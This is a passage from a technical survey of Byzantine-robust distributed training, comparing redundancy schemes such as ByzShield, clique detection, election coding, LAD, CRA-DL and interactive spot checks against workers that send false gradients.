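The votes often saved time despite the extra work. Every method withstood attackers who only reversed their gradients, but the median reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 five times as fast with votes as without. Individual steps were up to three times as fast with votes, mainly because the server had fewer vectors to process.

### An attacker who chooses which workers to corrupt

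All these probabilities assume that the attacker cannot target particular groups. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) considers an attacker who knows the assignment and chooses anew at every step which s workers to corrupt. Such an attacker corrupts exactly (r + 1)/2 workers, a bare majority, in each group it wants to win. In the cluster of 105 workers with r = 3, it can win five of the 35 groups by corrupting ten workers, whereas ten workers corrupted at random would win fewer than one group on average.

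If 105 workers are split into groups of r = 3, ten Byzantine workers can form a majority in five of the 35 groups. The attacker then controls 14% of the votes with less than 10% of the workers. Larger groups hardly help. The attacker can still take three of 21 groups (14%) with r = 5 and two of 15 (13%) with r = 7. In experiments with 25 workers in groups of five, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy found that when three workers were Byzantine, the median did worse after *DETOX*'s votes than when used alone.

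How serious this objection is depends on the attacker. Someone who owns ten machines in a large cluster can't choose which groups they land in, and if the server draws new groups at each step, knowing the old ones doesn't help. The objection is stronger against fixed groups, because an attacker has the entire training run to discover them and break into the right machines.

### Assignments with little overlap

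Separate groups are vulnerable because their members do all the same work, so two corrupt workers in a group of three can outvote the third on all of it. *ByzShield* limits this overlap. The server splits the batch into many small parts and gives each part to r workers, so that any two workers share at most one part. It then takes a vote on each part and computes the median of the winning results.

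One way to assign parts to workers uses Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. The server arranges l² parts, where l is prime, in an l × l grid with rows and columns numbered from 0. It then uses r Latin squares of the same size, numbered from 1, with r smaller than l. In square a, the cell in row i and column j contains the remainder when ai + j is divided by l. For each symbol in each square, a different worker receives the l parts whose cells contain that symbol, so the scheme uses rl workers.

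With l = 5 and r = 3, there are 15 workers and 25 parts. The worker for symbol 0 in the first square gets parts 0, 9, 13, 17 and 21, and the worker for symbol 0 in the second gets parts 0, 8, 11, 19 and 22, so they share only part 0. Any two workers from the same square share no parts, because each cell has one symbol. Any two from different squares share exactly one part, because their two equations have one solution. Two Byzantine workers can therefore corrupt at most one of the 25 parts, whereas with disjoint groups of three workers they could corrupt one group in five.

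The construction does not fit 105 workers, because l would be 35, which is not a prime power. It does fit 111, with l = 37 and r = 3. Ten Byzantine workers spread over the three squares form at most 33 pairs that share a part, so they can corrupt at most 33 of the 1,369 parts, or 2.4%. With separate groups, they could control five of the 37 groups, or 13.5%.

For other assignments, counting pairs is harder, and Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy use eigenvalues instead. Let H be the table of zeros and ones that records which of the n workers holds which part, and let μ be the second-largest eigenvalue of HHᵀ/(lr), whose largest is always 1. A small μ means that any small set of workers holds many different parts between them. By a known theorem about such graphs, s workers hold at least

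β = (sl/r) / (μ + (1 − μ)s/n)

different parts. Together they have sl copies. Every spoiled part uses up at least (r + 1)/2 of these copies, and every other part they hold uses up at least one, so the number of spoiled parts is at most

(sl − β) / ((r − 1)/2)

μ is 1, the worst possible value, for separate groups and 1/r for Latin squares. With five Byzantine workers among the 15, the bound is ten spoiled parts, but an exhaustive search found that the true maximum is eight. The second construction uses Ramanujan graphs, which have the smallest second eigenvalue possible. It also reaches μ = 1/r and allows some combinations that Latin squares do not, such as 25 workers, 25 parts and r = 5.

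Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with this 25-worker arrangement, always choosing the most damaging set of Byzantine workers. Against "A Little Is Enough" with three or five Byzantine workers, *ByzShield* averaged at least 20% higher accuracy than the median alone and *DETOX*. With nine Byzantine workers that reversed their gradients, the attacker won 60% of the votes in *DETOX*, which stayed at 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. The attacker won 36% of the votes in *ByzShield*, which still trained fairly well, although Multi-Krum without voting did better in that test.

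The overhead is mostly communication. Each worker must return a separate gradient for every part it holds, so it sends five full-length messages in this test and 37 in the cluster of 111. A full training run took 3.1 hours with the median alone, 4 hours with *DETOX* and 10.8 hours with *ByzShield*.

### Finding the honest workers in a graph of agreements

*ByzShield* does not use all the information in votes on many overlapping parts. If a worker lies about one part, that is also evidence about its answers on all the others. *Aspis* (2021) introduced a way to use this evidence, and *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) developed it further. The server creates one part for every possible set of r workers, so every pair of workers shares some parts. It then draws a graph with a point for each worker and a line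 between any two workers that agree on all the parts they share.

Honest workers always agree with one another, so they form a clique, a set of points in which every pair is joined by a line. This clique has at least n − s members. If Byzantine workers lie independently on all their parts, they disagree with every honest worker and are left out of the clique. The server then finds a single largest clique, trusts its members, and uses their answers for every part assigned to at least one of them. Finding the largest clique is hard in general, but it took at most 15 milliseconds for 100 workers.

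Colluding workers can stay hidden by lying selectively. Suppose that workers 1, 2 and 3 out of seven are Byzantine, and that they contradict workers 4, 5 and 6 but always agree with worker 7. The graph now has two cliques of four, {1, 2, 3, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, and the server cannot tell which is honest. It then goes back to a vote on each part, followed by a median. To keep up this disguise, the attackers can lie only on parts whose workers are all either Byzantine or among the s honest workers they contradict. They have a majority on half of these parts, so they can spoil at most

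C(2s, r)/2

parts, where C(2s, r) is the number of ways to choose r workers from 2s. For ten Byzantine workers among 105 and r = 3, that is 570 of 187,460 parts, or 0.3%.

However, the published detection rule can exclude an honest worker. Suppose the same three Byzantine workers lie only on the parts they share with worker 4 and with each other, and all send the same false vector. Worker 4 disagrees with all three, but no other workers disagree, so the single largest clique consists of everyone except worker 4. The server would exclude worker 4 and accept the false vectors. Worse, it would take a plain average, because the rule uses the median only when detection fails. A safer rule would treat detection as successful only if exactly one maximal clique (one not contained in a larger clique) has n − s or more workers. It would also use the median in every case, since no honest worker checks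 the parts that only Byzantine workers hold.

The next table compares the largest share of gradients that an attacker can corrupt when there are 15 workers and r = 3. The figures for the clique method apply when the server falls back on votes.

| Byzantine workers | No votes | Separate groups | Latin squares | Clique method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% | 2.2% |
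| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% | 13% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% | 24% |
| 7 | 47% | 60% | 56% | 40% |
| Gradients sent per worker | 1 | 1 | 5 | 91 |

The clique method suits only small clusters and small models, as the last row shows. With 105 workers, each would have to send 5,356 gradients per step. Even at the sizes Konstantinidis and colleagues tested, training took up to five times as long as with other methods. Against the "A Little Is Enough" attack, with two or four Byzantine workers among 15, they measured an average accuracy gain of at least 35% over the median and *DETOX*. But 15 workers require 455 parts, so the clique runs used 14,560 examples per step, compared with 480 for the others, and the votes may not explain the whole gain. Against reversed gradients, the method did worse than its small share of spoiled parts would suggest, which they attribute to the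 large batches.

Aspis+ is a lighter version of Aspis for attackers who control the same workers for many steps. It uses only 35 parts for 15 workers, shuffles the workers at each step, and records their disagreements across steps. A Byzantine worker soon contradicts more than s others, which no honest worker can do. In the experiments, the server identified all the Byzantine workers within five steps.

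Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations*, resolve the ambiguous cases by letting the server compute a few disputed parts itself. If each part has s + u copies, at least u of them are honest, so the server can reject any answer returned by fewer than u workers. Each remaining dispute that the server settles this way exposes at least u Byzantine workers, so s/u computations are always enough. With s = 4 and u = 2, six copies and two server computations replace the nine copies of an exact vote. This guarantees that every result is correct, but r must still be larger than s.

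Other recent work keeps r small and still uses the robust rule, but changes what workers send. In *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025), each worker encodes the gradients from its parts of the data into a single message, which avoids the heavier communication of *ByzShield* and the clique method. Li and colleagues also combine repeated gradients with a trimmed mean.

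### Votes on signs

*Election Coding for Distributed Learning* (Sohn, Han and colleagues, 2019) also starts from the problem of traffic. It builds on signSGD with majority vote, in which each worker sends only the sign of every gradient entry, using one bit instead of 32. The server takes the majority sign for each entry and moves the corresponding parameter by a fixed amount. A Byzantine worker can no longer send a large value such as −508, but it can still reverse the result of a close vote. In experiments by Rajput and colleagues, a constant attack by five of 45 workers reduced the accuracy of plain sign voting on CIFAR-10 to 34.9%, and voting first in groups of three raised it to 78.8%.

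Election coding uses two rounds of voting. Each part of the data goes to several workers. Each worker computes the sign of the gradient on each of its parts and sends the majority sign to the server, which then takes the majority of the workers' signs. This makes close results less common, because each worker's vote reflects several parts.

In the random version, the server gives each part to each worker with probability r/n, so a part has r copies on average. Let S be the size of a gradient entry divided by its standard deviation from part to part. Sohn and colleagues prove that if r is at least 2√(Cn ln n), for a constant C that the designer chooses, an honest worker sends the wrong sign with probability at most

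2 × max(2/n²ᶜ, e^(−√(Cn ln n) × S²/(2(S² + 4))))

The server's majority vote can still be right when every Byzantine worker sends the wrong sign, provided enough workers are honest. The required honest share approaches one half as n grows. In one example, 20% of the workers are Byzantine, each part has 128 examples, and the gradient entry is as large as the standard deviation for a single example. The server then has less than a 1% chance of getting the sign wrong in any cluster of 40 or more workers.

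This guarantee requires many copies in small clusters. For n = 40 and C = 1, the theorem requires about 24 copies, while DRACO's codes recover the whole gradient exactly with 17. When 20% of workers are Byzantine, the random code needs fewer copies only with about 120 workers or more. The guarantee also depends heavily on S. If the gradient entry is a tenth of the standard deviation for a single example, the theorem gives no guarantee for 40 workers, and gradients become small as training approaches a minimum.

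The deterministic version always gives the sign that an honest vote over all the parts would give. With five workers, one of them Byzantine (s = 1), worker 1 holds part 1, worker 2 holds parts 2 to 4, and the other three hold every part. Suppose three of the five parts have a negative sign, so the right answer is negative. Worker 1's honest answer is wrong only if part 1 is positive, and worker 2's only if at least two of its parts are positive. They can't both be wrong, because that would require three positive parts and there are only two. At most one honest answer is wrong and the Byzantine worker adds at most one more, so the right sign gets at least three of the five votes.

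This takes 3.8 copies per part, while the cyclic code needs three. With 105 workers and s = 10, 59 workers compute the entire gradient, and r is about 60, compared with 21 for an exact code. In return, messages need only one bit per entry. The result is also only as good as that of attack-free sign-based training, which discards the sizes of the gradients.

In practice, the random code worked with far fewer copies than the theorem requires. Sohn and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with nine workers, three of which reversed their signs. These are the minutes needed to reach three levels of accuracy:

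| Scheme | 60% | 79% | 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign vote without repeated work | 167 | 750 | never |
| Random code, r = 2 | 60 | 352 | 609 |
| Random code, r = 3 | 26 | 123 | 394 |

Another test, with six Byzantine workers among 15, used half the batch size to keep total computation at 1.5 times that of an uncoded run. The code still beat a median of full gradients, which needs 32 times as much communication.

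Later work has looked more closely at the sign vote itself. *SignSGD with Federated Voting* (2024) treats the workers' signs as noisy copies of one bit, as in a repetition code, and replaces the simple majority with a weighted one to make a wrong result less likely. Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, ask how much protection the vote gives without any repeated work. The worst that colluding workers can do is to send the opposite of the true sign in every entry. If an honest worker has the right sign with probability p, the right side can expect (1 − ε)np votes, which is a majority only if

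ε < 1 − 1/(2p)

The vote in a given entry then fails with probability at most

√((1 − ε)p(1 − p)) / (2√n((1 − ε)p − 1/2))

With 105 workers, 10% of them Byzantine, the upper bound on the probability that a majority vote is wrong is 8% if each honest worker is right with probability p = 80%, but 57% if p = 60%. The lower value of p is typical of entries where the gradient is small compared with the noise. At p = 60%, the vote can tolerate a Byzantine share of at most 17%, and this limit falls to zero as p approaches one half. The first round of election coding raises p. A worker that takes the majority over three independent parts of the data, each right 60% of the time, is right 65% of the time, which would raise the limit to about 23%. The real gain is less certain, because workers that share parts also share their mistakes.

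## Redundant gradients combined with a trimmed mean

An exact code needs at least 2s + 1 copies of every partial gradient, but fewer copies can still help a robust aggregation rule. The rule's error depends on how much the honest messages differ, and workers that compute overlapping sets of gradients send similar messages. In March 2026, Li and colleagues used this idea in a scheme called LAD. LAD leaves the false messages in and makes the honest ones more similar, whereas DETOX uses its copies to outvote false gradients before it applies a rule.

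### How LAD works

The server divides the data into n parts and gives every worker a copy of all of them. Each training step then has four stages:

1. The server arranges the n parts in a random order around a circle and sends this order to the workers.
2. It gives each worker a different starting position at random. The worker's task is the r consecutive parts from that position.
3. Each honest worker computes the r partial gradients and sends their average, one vector with d entries.
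4. The server applies a robust rule, such as the trimmed mean, to the n messages and uses the result to update the model.

The cyclic assignment looks like DRACO's, but the method uses no complex weights or decoder, and r can be any number from 1 to n.

In the earlier five-worker example, the partial gradients were 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, with a mean of 4. The last worker sent −100, and the trimmed mean was 0. With r = 3 and the parts in that order, the correct messages are 0, 3.3, 6.7, 6.7 and 3.3. If the last worker again sends −100, the trimmed mean drops −100 and one 6.7 and averages the rest to get 3.3, which is much closer to 4. But three copies are enough for DRACO to recover exactly 4 when one worker is Byzantine. LAD is therefore only worth using when r is below 2s + 1, because once r reaches that value, an exact code needs no more computation.

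Unlike a majority vote, LAD tolerates tiny rounding differences between workers, because honest messages differ anyway. The workers can therefore use mixed hardware and ordinary software.

### Why the honest messages move closer together

Let β² be an upper limit on the average squared distance between the n partial gradients and their mean. A worker that sends one randomly chosen partial gradient is off by β² on average. The average of r independent choices would be off by β²/r. A worker in LAD never draws the same part twice in a step, which reduces the figure a little further, to

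β² × (n − r) / (r(n − 1))

For n = 100, the factor after β² is 0.19 at r = 5, 0.09 at r = 10 and 0.04 at r = 20. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the r in the denominator, so the first few extra gradients help most.

The rule's error bound is κ times the spread of the honest messages, so it shrinks by the same factor as the spread. With 20 Byzantine workers among 100, the trimmed mean's proven κ is 2.67. The bound on its squared error in one step is then 2.67β² without repeated work and averages 0.24β² with r = 10. At r = 20, the standard deviation of the honest messages is a fifth of its value without repeated work, so attackers who hide inside the honest spread, as in "A Little Is Enough", have to reduce their shift accordingly.

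These figures are averages over the server's random choices. They hold even if different workers are Byzantine at each step, provided the attacker picks them before learning that step's tasks.

Redundancy also preserves data assigned to Byzantine workers, because honest workers compute gradients on the same parts. Li and colleagues prove that the cyclic assignment minimizes their measure of how unevenly the honest messages weight the parts. Their proof uses only the fact that every part has exactly r copies, so other balanced assignments, including separate groups, are equally good by this measure.

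### The convergence theorem

The theorem covers smooth losses, including non-convex ones, and a small fixed step size. It limits the average squared length of the true gradient over T steps to the sum of two terms. One falls in proportion to 1/T, and the other is an error that remains however long training runs. For a large cluster in which r is a fixed share of n, and leaving out constants, Li and colleagues compare the remaining errors as follows:

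- β²√(κn(n − r) / (rs(n − s))) for LAD
- β²κ for the robust rule alone.

LAD's error is smaller if r is at least n²/(κs(n − s) + n). With 100 workers, 65 of them honest, and κ = 1.5, this threshold is 2.8, so three gradients per worker should be enough. At r = n the error is zero, because all honest workers then send the same average, which the rule has to return.

The comparison is less favourable once the constants are included. The theorem also requires

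4κs(n − r) / (r(n − s)(n − 1)) < 1

and in the same example the left side is 1.06 at r = 3, so there is no guarantee until r = 4. The table gives the full bound for a very small step size. The entry for the rule alone is the 4κG² that Allouah and colleagues proved, with G equal to β.

| r | Spread of honest messages | Bound on the remaining squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (rule alone) | 1.00β² | 6.0β² |
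| 3 | 0.33β² | none |
| 4 | 0.24β² | 11β² |
| 5 | 0.19β² | 5.3β² |
| 10 | 0.09β² | 1.7β² |
| 20 | 0.04β² | 0.8β² |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The proven advantage therefore starts at r = 5. An exact code for 35 Byzantine workers would need r = 71, so LAD offers a useful guarantee with a small fraction of that redundancy.

The value κ = 1.5 is optimistic, though. No rule can have a κ below 1.17 with 35 Byzantine workers among 100, and the trimmed mean's proven κ is 15.2. With κ = 15.2, the theorem gives no guarantee until r = 25. With only 20 Byzantine workers, the trimmed mean meets the condition from r = 3.

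Some of the bound's looseness comes from the proof. The honest spread falls in proportion to the factor (n − r)/(r(n − 1)), but the bound falls roughly with the square root of that factor. Setting one free constant in the proof to 1/n removes the square root under the same condition on r. In the example, this lowers the bound at r = 20 from 0.8β² to 0.4β².

### The regression test

Li and colleagues tested LAD on a linear regression with 100 parameters and 100 artificial examples, one for each part of the data. To make the examples heterogeneous, they generated each example's target value from a different set of random parameters. Twenty of the 100 workers were Byzantine and used sign flipping, multiplying their correct messages by −2.

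The plain average did worst. LAD with a trimmed mean reached a lower loss than the trimmed mean alone, and the gap grew with r. Nearest-neighbour mixing before the trimmed mean improved the results further. DRACO was the most accurate, but each worker had to compute 41 gradients per step. At r = 20, LAD came very close to DRACO's loss with about half the computation.

A second test, with r = 10, compared two levels of heterogeneity among the examples. At both levels, LAD beat the same rules without repeated work, and its advantage was larger when the examples differed more. This fits the theory, since LAD works by reducing the differences between honest messages.

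The evidence is still thin, because the model had only 100 parameters, too few to show much about neural networks, and sign flipping was the only attack tested. In the digit test by Allouah and colleagues, sign flipping was the most damaging of the five attacks for the trimmed mean alone, but "A Little Is Enough" did more harm after mixing. Sign flipping alone may therefore be too easy a test for the version of LAD that did best.

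The trimmed mean's parameter is also questionable, because it was set to 0.1 although 20% of the workers were Byzantine. If this is the share that the server drops at each end, up to ten false values could remain in every entry, and the proven κ doesn't apply. The setting was the same with and without LAD, but it may have made the trimmed mean alone look worse than necessary.

The comparison gives every method the same number of steps, although LAD needs more computation per step. At r = 20, its workers compute 20 times as many gradients as workers in the runs without repeated work. They also need access to the whole data set, because the random tasks can include any part of it. This is easy in a cluster with shared storage but hard for volunteers on home connections.

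### Compressed messages

In Com-LAD, each worker also compresses its average before sending it. The compressor must be unbiased, meaning that its output equals the original vector on average, and its mean squared error may be at most δ times the vector's squared length. One example is random sparsification, which keeps a random selection of entries, sets the rest to zero, and scales up the kept entries to compensate. If a worker keeps 30 of 100 entries, it multiplies them by 3.33, and δ is 2.33.

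Unlike DRACO's decoders, a robust rule can handle compressed messages, but compression makes honest workers' messages differ in a way that more copies don't remove. Even at r = n, where all honest workers compute the same vector, each keeps different entries, so the error does not vanish. The server could avoid this by choosing the same entries for every worker to keep.

In the test, 30 of the 100 workers were now Byzantine, but the trimming parameter was again 0.1. Each worker kept 30 of the 100 entries, and r was 3. Com-LAD with mixing and a trimmed mean reached the lowest loss. With the trimmed mean alone, Com-LAD beat the trimmed mean without repeated work but did slightly worse than an older method that removes suspicious messages based on their length. The aggregation rule therefore mattered as much as the repeated gradients.

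The theorem for Com-LAD does not cover this test. With 30 Byzantine workers among 100, κ is at least 0.75, and the theorem then requires δ to be below 0.33 even at r = n. The compressor's δ was seven times that limit. The good result is evidence that the method can work under these conditions, but there is no proof that it will.

The test also left out some of the strongest competing methods. Li and colleagues excluded variance-reduction methods because these use each worker's past messages, which are unreliable if a worker that is honest now may have been Byzantine earlier. Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, name Byz-DASHA-PAGE, which reduces the variance of honest messages with a form of momentum, as the state of the art. They also warn that simply adding compression to a robust rule can severely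 weaken its protection. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* uses double momentum.

### A fixed assignment: coded robust aggregation

Three of the five researchers behind LAD had already combined repeated gradients with a robust rule in CRA-DL, a scheme from the 2025 paper *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*. CRA-DL keeps the same assignment throughout training, so a worker stores only the parts it needs.

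The server divides the data into M parts, often many more than there are workers. Each part goes to about r workers, so each worker holds Mr/n parts. The assignment is pairwise balanced, meaning any two workers share the same number of parts, Mr²/n². In practice, the researchers assigned parts at random, which comes close to this. An honest worker divides each of its partial gradients by the number of workers that hold that part, and sends the sum. If all n workers are honest, their messages add up to exactly the true gradient. The server applies a robust rule to the messages, as in LAD.

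The analysis uses a different measure of robustness, from *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023). A rule is a robust bounded aggregation rule if its squared error is at most C² times the largest squared distance between an honest message and the honest mean. The constant C depends on the rule and on the share of Byzantine workers. Because this bound uses the largest squared distance instead of the average that κ multiplies, a single unusual honest worker can make it large.

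With M = n and equal numbers of copies, the squared distance between any two honest messages is at most

8(1 − r/n)² × (β² + ‖g‖²/n²)

where g is the true gradient and β now limits the distance of every partial gradient from the mean. Without repeated work, the corresponding limit is 4β². The bound for CRA-DL reaches zero at r = n, but it only drops below 4β² when r is more than 29% of n. It allows for the case in which all the gradients that two workers do not share point in the worst possible directions, so it gives no credit for differences that cancel out.

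This makes the convergence theorem much weaker than LAD's. With equal numbers of copies, it requires

1 − r/n < 1 / (2√2 × C)

With 20 Byzantine workers among 100, the theorem's condition for the trimmed mean holds only if r, the number of copies, is at least 63. An exact code needs only 41 copies and leaves no error. With 10 Byzantine workers, the theorem requires 34 copies and an exact code requires 21. The theorem's condition holds for every r only when about 5% of the workers or fewer are Byzantine.

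| | CRA-DL | LAD |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Fixed before training | New random tasks at each step |
| Data stored by each worker | A share of r/n | All |
| Measure of honest spread | Largest difference | Average difference |
| Smallest r with a guarantee (trimmed mean, 20 of 100 Byzantine) | 63 | 3 |

The experiments used far fewer copies than the theorem requires. The first was a linear regression with 100 workers and 1,000 examples. Each worker held 40 examples, so there were four copies of each. Twenty workers flipped the signs of their messages. With all four robust rules tested, CRA-DL learned faster than the same rule without repeated work. It also beat an ideal server that knew which workers were Byzantine and averaged the rest. That server lost the examples assigned to the Byzantine workers in each step, while CRA-DL usually still had honest copies of them.

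With ten Byzantine workers, four copies and a median gave nearly the same results as training without an attack. By comparison, the exact scheme of Hofmeister and colleagues needs 11 copies when the server computes some gradients itself, and a code that leaves all the computing to the workers would need 21.

When all examples came from the same distribution, additional copies made training faster, but every setting reached a similar, very small loss. When the examples differed, additional copies also lowered the final loss.

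The second experiment is the only one in the two papers that trains a neural network. One hundred workers, 20 of them Byzantine, trained a small digit classifier with ten copies of each part, and the server took a median. CRA-DL did best both when the parts were random mixtures and when each part contained only one digit. In the one-digit case, the median without repeated work did worse than the plain average. A worker without redundancy had examples of only one digit, while a worker with ten random parts had examples of between six and seven different digits on average.

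Shuffling the images first would provide that variety without extra computation, so the one-digit test overstates the benefit of repeated work. The test with random mixtures is fairer, although CRA-DL's workers still processed ten times as many images per step as the others.

CRA-DL's proof also assumes that a new random set of workers is Byzantine at every step. If the same workers stay Byzantine, a fixed assignment can lose data permanently. With 1,000 parts, four copies of each and 20 Byzantine workers among 100, about one part on average has all its copies on Byzantine workers. An attacker who knows the assignment and can choose which workers to corrupt could control every copy of more parts. LAD avoids this permanent loss by drawing new tasks at each step.

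### Momentum as a cheaper alternative

Neither paper compares its scheme with worker momentum, which also brings honest messages closer together. The comparison is important for LAD because it randomly assigns each worker different parts at every step, so the differences between honest workers behave like random noise, which momentum can average out. A worker that computes one randomly chosen partial gradient per step and sends a running average of roughly the last ten could reduce this spread about as much as LAD does with r = 10, with a tenth of the computation. The averaged gradients would be slightly out of date because the model changes between steps.

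Li and colleagues designed LAD for attackers who control different workers at each step, a setting in which momentum fails. But a faulty chip stays in the same machine, and a hostile participant in an open training run usually keeps control of the same computers. For those threats, LAD still has to outperform momentum with a trimmed mean, given the same amount of computation.

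## Detecting false gradients by questions and spot checks

In most of the schemes described so far, each worker sends its message once and the server has to decode whatever arrives. Exact recovery then takes 2s + 1 copies of every partial gradient. *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2023) showed that s + 1 copies are enough if the server can ask follow-up questions and compute a few gradients itself.

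With s + 1 copies, at least one comes from an honest worker, so if all the copies agree, they are correct. If they disagree, the server has to find which workers sent false values. This takes little work, because two workers that report different sums must also report different values for at least one term, and the server can compute that term itself. With only s copies, the method would fail, because all of them could come from Byzantine workers that send the same false value.

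### The envelope game

Hofmeister and colleagues explain the idea with a game. Alice, Bob and Carol know eight numbers, each sealed in its own envelope. Two of the three are liars, but Dan does not know which. He must find the sum of the numbers and be right every time. He may ask questions and open envelopes, but he wants to open as few as possible.

Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 1, 3 and 2, which add up to 21. Carol is honest. Alice claims that the first number is 6, Bob claims that the sixth is 8, and both stick to the truth about the rest. Asking every player for every number would take 24 questions. Dan asks for sums instead:

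| Dan asks for | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all eight | 25 | 28 | 21 |
| Sum of numbers 1 to 4 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of numbers 1 and 2 | 9 | 5 | |
| Number 1 | 6 | 2 | |
| Sum of numbers 5 and 6 | | 13 | 6 |
| Number 5 | | 5 | 5 |

Dan starts with Alice and Bob, whose totals differ. He asks each of them for the sum of the first four numbers, then the sum of the first two, then the first number alone, and their answers differ each time. He opens envelope 1, finds a 2, and knows that Alice lied.

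Bob and Carol still give different totals. They agree on the first four numbers, so they must disagree on the last four. They disagree on the sum of numbers 5 and 6 but agree on number 5, so Bob must be claiming 8 for number 6 and Carol 1. Dan opens envelope 6, finds a 1, and knows that Bob lied too. Carol's total of 21 is therefore correct. Dan has asked 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 questions, which is the most that this method ever needs here. (The 2023 paper counts 15 for the same game.)

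One envelope would not have been enough. If Dan had opened only envelope 1, he would have caught Alice, but he would not have known whether Bob or Carol was lying about number 6, and so whether the sum was 21 or 28.

### From envelopes to gradients

In training, the numbers are partial gradients and the players are workers that all have the same data, as in a group of the repetition code. Opening an envelope means that the server computes one partial gradient itself. Each group has s + 1 workers, and every worker first sends the sum of its gradients as usual. If all the sums in a group agree, the server accepts them and asks nothing. Otherwise it holds a match between two workers:

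1. The server picks two workers whose sums differ, and one entry in which they differ. From now on, the workers send single numbers instead of vectors with d entries.
2. It asks one of the two, the challenger, for the sum of the first half of the gradients in that entry. The other worker accepts or rejects this number with a single bit.
3. If the other worker rejects it, the dispute is in the first half. If it accepts, the dispute must be in the second half, because the totals differ. The server repeats step 2 on the disputed half until only one partial gradient is left.
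4. The server computes that partial gradient. If the challenger's value is right, the other worker has lied, and otherwise the challenger has. The server expels the liar.

The server holds further matches until all the remaining workers in the group agree. A Byzantine worker can't escape by changing its answers partway through a match, because this only changes which gradient the search ends at. An honest worker's answers all fit the true gradients, so the server's own result can never contradict them. Each match therefore expels at least one Byzantine worker and no honest one, and s matches are always enough.

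This argument requires exact addition, because the server finds the second half of a sum by subtracting the first half from the total. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, rounding can make the result wrong. If an honest challenger's two gradients are 10⁹ and 0.5, its total rounds to 10⁹, and the subtraction gives 0 for the second gradient. The server then computes that gradient itself, gets 0.5, and expels the honest challenger because the values differ. A real system could avoid this by converting gradient entries to integers before adding them.

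Workers also need separate gradients for individual training examples, which ordinary software adds up without storing. In a dispute, a worker could recompute its gradients once and keep only the disputed entry of each. For 10,000 examples, it would store only 10,000 numbers, so the main overhead would be the time for the second computation.

### Copies against local computations

The later method of Rajesh and colleagues uses additional copies to reduce the number of gradients that the server has to compute. With r = s + u copies, any answer with fewer than u supporters is false. At the end of a match, the other workers on both sides of the dispute vote on the challenger's value. The server computes the gradient only if each side has at least u votes, and each time it does, it finds at least u liars. It therefore computes at most ⌊s/u⌋ gradients per step, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

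No scheme that uses such groups can guarantee exact recovery with fewer. To prove this, Hofmeister and colleagues use a symmetrization attack, which makes two situations look the same to the server, as in the proof of the 2s + 1 bound. In a group of s + u workers, the s Byzantine ones split into ⌊s/u⌋ teams of u, and any left over behave honestly. Each team chooses a different partial gradient, agrees on a false value for it, and answers every question as if that value were true. For each disputed gradient, u workers then support one value and the other s support another.

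If the server computes fewer than ⌊s/u⌋ gradients, at least one dispute remains open, and two explanations fit everything it has received:

- The u workers are Byzantine, and the other s give the true value.
- The u workers are the only honest ones in the group, and the other s are all Byzantine.

The true sum differs between the two cases, so the server's answer is wrong in one of them. Asking more questions doesn't help, because every worker answers consistently. The envelope game is an example with s = 2 and u = 1, where Alice and Bob are each a team of one.

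For ten Byzantine workers, the trade-off is:

| Copies of each gradient | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14–15 | 16–20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients the server may have to compute | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The minimum number of copies is usually the best choice. With 10,000 training examples, a twelfth copy adds 10,000 gradient computations at every step and saves the server at most five. Extra copies are more useful against stragglers. With 13 copies, the server can tolerate two stragglers and ten Byzantine workers if it computes up to ten gradients, while a code without questions would need 23 copies.

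### Traffic and delay

Hofmeister and colleagues calculated the communication for one group with s = 10, 10,000 training examples and gradients of a million 16-bit entries. DRACO would need 21 workers, and their scheme needs 11. Each worker's first message is 2 megabytes, so the total falls from 42 to 22 megabytes, a saving of 48%. By the paper's formula, the workers' answers to the server's questions add only 2,425 bits at most, or about 300 bytes. In return, the server has to compute up to ten gradients itself, while each worker computes 10,000.

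These numbers come from formulas, not a training run. They are for a single group, in which every worker computes the entire gradient, so using several machines brings no speedup. The percentage saved is the same with more groups.

The workers' answers are not much longer than the minimum. In the symmetrization attack, the server must find out exactly which ten of the 10,000 gradients are in dispute. There are about 2¹¹¹ ways to choose ten, so the workers have to send at least 111 bits.

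The delay is more serious. Getting from 10,000 gradients to one takes 14 halvings, because 10,000 is between 2¹³ and 2¹⁴. Each halving takes two rounds of messages, because the server must forward the challenger's number to the other worker and wait for its vote. With a final round for the group's vote, a match takes 2 × 14 + 1 = 29 rounds. Ten Byzantine workers can force ten matches in a row, so the worst case is 290 rounds in a single training step. That takes 14.5 seconds over the internet at 50 milliseconds per round, but only about 0.03 seconds in a data centre at 0.1 milliseconds per round.

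The 2023 version is faster because both workers send their numbers at the same time. A match then takes 14 rounds, and the worst case is 140. Sending the numbers together roughly doubles the tiny amount of data in the answers, which seems worthwhile when the connection is slow.

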